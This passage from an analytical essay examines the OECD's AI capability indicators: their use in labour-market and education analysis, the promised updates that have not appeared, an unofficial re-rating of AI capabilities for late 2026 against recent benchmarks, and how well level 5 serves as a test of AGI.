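Another option is to look at what people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index matches millions of conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks, but the OECD points out that it covers only work that people do by chatting with an LLM. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, instead surveyed a representative sample of US workers. They found that exposure scores explain some of the differences in AI use between occupations, but far from all of them. In most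 occupations, fewer than half of workers had adopted generative AI. People with the same job, and so the same capability gap, often differ in whether they use AI.

Workers also differ in how well they could cope with losing their jobs. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), studied the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. About 26.5 million of them were in occupations where workers have above-average means of moving to other work. Another 6.1 million were in highly exposed occupations, mostly clerical and administrative, where people would find it hard to adapt. The OECD's result for office jobs matters most for these workers, but the gap index alone can't distinguish them from exposed workers who would easily find other work.

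All of these measures also depend on how well O*NET describes jobs. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), results vary with the O*NET data researchers choose, and researchers studying other countries have to convert US occupations into international categories. An estimate for Spain made this way assumes that Spanish clerks do roughly the same work as American clerks.

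### Teaching and learning goals

The OECD expects AI to affect education, where it could take over part of what teachers do and change what students need to learn.

The OECD suggests that if AI could reliably give instruction and feedback, teachers might spend more time mentoring, motivating students and dealing with difficult relationships in the classroom. The scales partly support this. Scoring essays is a typical level 3 language task, and AI had reached that level by November 2024, but adapting lessons to a class requires higher levels than AI's ratings on all three scales in the example above. The two tasks are hard to separate, though, because teachers learn what their students have misunderstood partly by marking their work. A teacher who hands over the marking may therefore become worse at adapting lessons.

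The argument about learning goals is that if AI can do many of the tasks students will later do as adults, at work and elsewhere, schools may have less reason to teach those tasks. The OECD notes that AI already outperforms students on many educational tests, including PISA, and suggests that some goals may become less relevant while others, such as creativity or ethical judgement, become more important.

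The scales don't really support the examples of creativity and ethical judgement. AI is rated 3 for creativity, which is as high as its rating on any of the nine scales, and level 4 for creativity matches the general population. If schools chose their goals by the size of the gap between AI and people, they would pick social interaction or handling objects before creativity. Ethical judgement has no scale of its own. There may be excellent reasons to teach both, but they have to come from outside the scales.

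A small gap is also a weak reason to stop teaching something. Students write essays partly to learn to organise their thoughts, and do arithmetic partly so they can tell when an answer is absurd. An adult who never learned either skill would have trouble checking an AI system's work. The scales compare AI with fully developed human abilities and don't cover how people acquire them, so they can't show which skills a student could safely skip.

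The OECD accepts that the indicators can't determine how far to reduce the teacher's role or what students should learn, and says that these decisions depend on society's values. The size of the gap between AI and human capabilities would hardly matter if, for example, parents wanted a person to teach their six-year-old to read even when a machine could do it better, or a country wanted every citizen to be able to follow a budget debate without help.

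## How the framework has been received and how its ratings have aged

So far, the OECD has been the main user of its own indicators. It built its exposure measure on them, and it introduced a database of what AI means for different occupations on 1 April 2026, at a conference session called *AI's Implications for work*. The clearest outside use is in the Funcas study, which uses the gap index rather than the nine scales directly.

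Most other coverage announces or summarizes the report. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform published a summary, and Malta's digital authority, the MDIA, posted much the same text. CADE, a civil-society project, also published a neutral summary, *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*. There is little sign yet that any government has based a decision on the ratings. Some press coverage makes stronger claims than the OECD does. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* describes some occupations as "threatened by robotics and machine vision", although the exposure measure doesn't forecast job losses.

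The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted by February 2026 on Futurium, a European Commission platform, invited people to send benchmarks and join pilot projects. Two people had commented by the middle of that month. One pointed out that health and education systems take years to reform, while AI can change within months, and suggested tracking the difference.

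Researchers mostly cite the indicators without applying them. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) refer to them as a related set of categories but build their own scales. Most of the team is from the University of Cambridge, and one author is at a UK ministry. Another author, José Hernández-Orallo, contributed to the OECD project earlier and also co-wrote *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, so some of the most closely related research isn't fully independent of the project.

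Little criticism of the indicators themselves has been published. This is only weak evidence that researchers agree with them, since few people have used them and the OECD expected many to disagree. There is more criticism of the general approach. Prunty and colleagues argue that expert judgements about AI go out of date quickly and are unreliable even when new, because AI systems are opaque and fail differently from people. They would rather ask experts what their own work requires, because experts know this better and it changes more slowly.

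### The promised updates

The OECD planned to update its ratings regularly. The table compares the timetable in the OECD's method chapter with what has happened.

| Plan | Date set by the OECD | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks | June 2025 | Announced with the beta report |
| First update of the ratings | Early 2026 | No new ratings seem to have appeared |
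| Monthly survey of an expert panel | 2026 | Absent from the project's page in June 2026 |
| First analysis of possible AI breakthroughs | 2026 | Absent from the project's page in June 2026 |
| Workshop on missing tests | 2026 | Absent from the project's page in June 2026 |
| Work on new tests | 2027 | Not yet due |

In February 2026, Futurium still presented the indicators as a beta version. In June, the OECD's project page featured the exposure measure but no new ratings. The OECD's two stated priorities for 2026 were linking AI capabilities to jobs and keeping the indicators up to date. It delivered on the first, and some of the other work may be continuing unpublished.

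The delay matters because the first update was supposed to cover reasoning models such as o3 and R1, along with the AI agents released in 2025, which can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. Newer systems have overtaken all of those, and the only published ratings still describe the AI of two years ago.

The expert panel would have been particularly useful because several of the scales have hardly any benchmarks, and without a panel they have no regular source of evidence. The OECD modelled the panel on a University of Chicago panel of economists and wanted it to review statements about capabilities that public benchmarks don't cover.

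### The 2024 ratings and the AI of late 2026

The right-hand column below is an unofficial reading of the evidence, not a set of OECD ratings.

| Scale | OECD rating, November 2024 | Unofficial reading, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 2 | At least 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | At least 3, now for LLMs too |
| Language | 3 | At least 3, possibly 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Probably still 3 |
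| Vision | 3 | Probably still 3 |
| Manipulation | 2 | Too little evidence |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Too little evidence |
| Social interaction | 2 | Too little evidence |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Too little evidence |

The judgement that has aged worst is that LLMs were near level 1 for problem solving. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert up to a day. One problem, about black holes, requires an agent to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, rework the equations for four, write a program to solve them and interpret the output.

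The agents had to do all this without hints. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the answers right, at an average of under $3 per problem. Without internet access, it still got 92%.

AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted these agents had no formal expertise in mathematics. This suggests that an expert no longer has to set up the problem. The need for one was among the OECD's main doubts about LLMs.

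Levels 4 and 5 are harder to judge because the physics problems were "turn-the-crank" ones, which require known techniques but little originality. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists must also construct theories, ask good questions and turn those questions into calculations. The best AI agents could do most of the calculations, but none had yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

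The results in mathematics also undermine the OECD's argument that LLMs can't go far beyond what people have already written, because nobody had written a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for them to learn from. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. With these results, the OECD no longer needs a chess program as its example of level 3.

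Creativity is unusually easy to recognise in mathematics, though, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. No comparable check exists for a funny and fitting wedding speech, the OECD's example of level 4. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, leaves creativity out of its list of abilities partly because the quality of a new work is so subjective. Level 5 also requires a system to decide for itself what to make, but people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before AI solved it.

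AI's progress in vision looks less dramatic. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and closely related questions. Some drop is expected by chance, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

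*HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses in AI models, using 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer. The tasks range from reading text to tracking objects.

The OECD requires reliable performance, so these mistakes count against a higher rating, but they don't rule one out. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so their benchmark probably exaggerates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Both benchmarks also test general-purpose models, whereas the OECD's rating drew on specialised vision applications, which may do better. Level 4 also requires a system to cope with large changes in lighting and improve from its own feedback, and counting mugs in a photograph tests neither ability.

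For language, the OECD named three weaknesses: analytical reasoning, hallucination and the inability to learn while in use. The first has largely gone, judging by the physics and mathematics results. Everyday reasoning has improved as well. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test that includes social reasoning and trick questions, was designed to show where people still beat LLMs. That claim is now crossed out on its website, along with scores of 83.7% for people and 81.9% for the top model. The human score came from only nine people, so the two-point gap was always weak evidence of a human advantage.

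There is less evidence of progress in learning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, gave GPT-5 none of the ten points available for storing new long-term memories, though GPT-5 is now an old model and newer systems may do better. Most of the agents in *TheoPhysEval* lost little accuracy when they couldn't search the web, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature. But Level 4 on the knowledge scale requires a system to learn step by step from contact with the world, so memorising papers wouldn't be enough to reach it.

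Social interaction and metacognition are hard to re-rate. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for both, and for attention and learning. An agent that works on a hard problem for hours probably has to monitor its own progress, but a correct final answer doesn't show how well it did so.

There is also too little evidence to re-rate manipulation and robotic intelligence. Prunty and colleagues note that systems that otherwise seem highly capable are still fragile when perceiving and acting in natural, visually complex surroundings. This fits the OECD's view in 2024, but it is a general remark and not a test of the latest robots.

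The OECD's 2025 summary that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales" needs revising. Although concrete calculations are only part of problem solving, Chandra and colleagues think some models may already surpass the best human researchers at them.

### Level 5 as a test of AGI

The OECD suggests using level 5 on all nine scales as a test of AGI. One advantage of this test is that it doesn't average the scores, so a serious weakness on one scale is enough to rule out AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult, gives ten abilities equal weight and adds up the scores, for a total of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory would still earn nine points for its speed, although it is doubtful that a system that can't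 retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the average.

But the test is stricter than the OECD's own definition of AGI, which covers cognitive and social abilities. The nine scales include manipulation and robotic intelligence, so an AI that matched people at everything except handling objects would meet the definition but fail the test. Some level 5 descriptions also go beyond what any human can do, so an AI could equal people in every respect and still not reach level 5 on all the scales.

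Unlike the OECD indicators, *A Definition of AGI* does not test physical abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), it starts from a standard psychological list of 16 abilities and excludes six that are physical or sensory, such as touch and smell. An AI with no robot attached could therefore score 100%. For years, AI could qualify as AGI under one framework but not the other, even if everyone agreed on what the systems could do.

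The OECD contrasts its scales with Google DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems by how capable and how general they are. The OECD considers DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI, a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" across all tasks, too abstract to measure. The comparison is a little unfair because DeepMind's definition requires beating all humans, while level 5 on the OECD scales requires only matching humans.

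DeepMind's newer framework is more concrete. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and propose giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it.

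This would give every domain the same human reference group, which the OECD's scales lack, and would use private test questions and independent checks rather than experts' impressions. But it is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Some of the missing tests are also in domains where the OECD had to rely on judgement.

### Whether the yardstick stays still

The OECD claims that human abilities are a stable standard for measuring AI. This claim is more convincing for the top of each scale than for the levels below it. The scales assume that a system masters the lower levels first, so a model that can do research-level physics but sometimes fails at elementary reasoning is hard to place.

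Human abilities may change too. The same Futurium commenter who raised the slow pace of reform suggested monitoring whether people keep their skills and their ability to make decisions after years of working with AI. If they don't, AI could match the average worker partly because workers' abilities had declined.

An alternative is to rate the test questions instead of the AI systems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses written instructions for rating how much of each ability a question demands. An LLM applies them to thousands of benchmark questions, and a system's ability is estimated from how its success rate changes as the demands rise. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her jumps, since the bar may have been low.

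Researchers can assess a new model by running it on the questions, without reconvening a panel. The scales are also meant to have a true zero and equal steps, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, whereas the OECD's levels are only ranks. But *General Scales* reports that both people and LLMs find it hard to distinguish more than five levels with a single set of instructions, which favours the OECD's simpler format.

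Prunty and colleagues used this method to profile six AI systems on 18 cognitive capabilities and asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was to their work. The systems' performance varied more between capabilities than between model families. This approach should age better than the OECD's, since the profiles can be updated separately from the job requirements. But unlike the OECD's levels, importance ratings don't set a minimum, so a system could look suitable for a job while falling short on something essential. The OECD's levels also cover physical work.

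### Large effects without human equivalence

AI can change the economy, or do harm, long before it matches people on every scale. The OECD partly accepts this. It says that many jobs need only the abilities at the lower end of the scales, and that AI is likely to soon affect jobs requiring levels 2 and 3. It adds that robots far less dexterous than people can still affect employment in factories, where firms can standardise the objects and surroundings.

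The events of 2026 show that this answer is incomplete, though it is a good one for routine work. AI now does calculations that few people could do, yet it still makes mistakes about simple pictures. A physicist's job may change a great deal even if AI falls short of several of the levels the job requires.

The levels also leave out cost and speed. An AI system that solves a problem for $3 will have a much larger effect than one that solves it for $30,000, but both would get the same rating. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed across all the faculties because, for example, a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. The OECD calls working faster or more accurately than people "quantitatively superhuman" performance and doesn't rate a system higher for it.

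The omission also matters for safety. The OECD says that where level 5 remains out of reach, policy makers can weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence instead of conjecture. A minister could easily take too much reassurance from this, because a system with a low rating for physical manipulation may still be able to break into a computer network.

Two systems with identical ratings on all nine scales could still differ greatly in how dangerous they are to deploy, because harm depends on what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which cites the OECD's report, argues for measuring these tendencies alongside capabilities. Burnell and colleagues likewise want evaluations to cover how readily a system takes risks and how well it fits human values.
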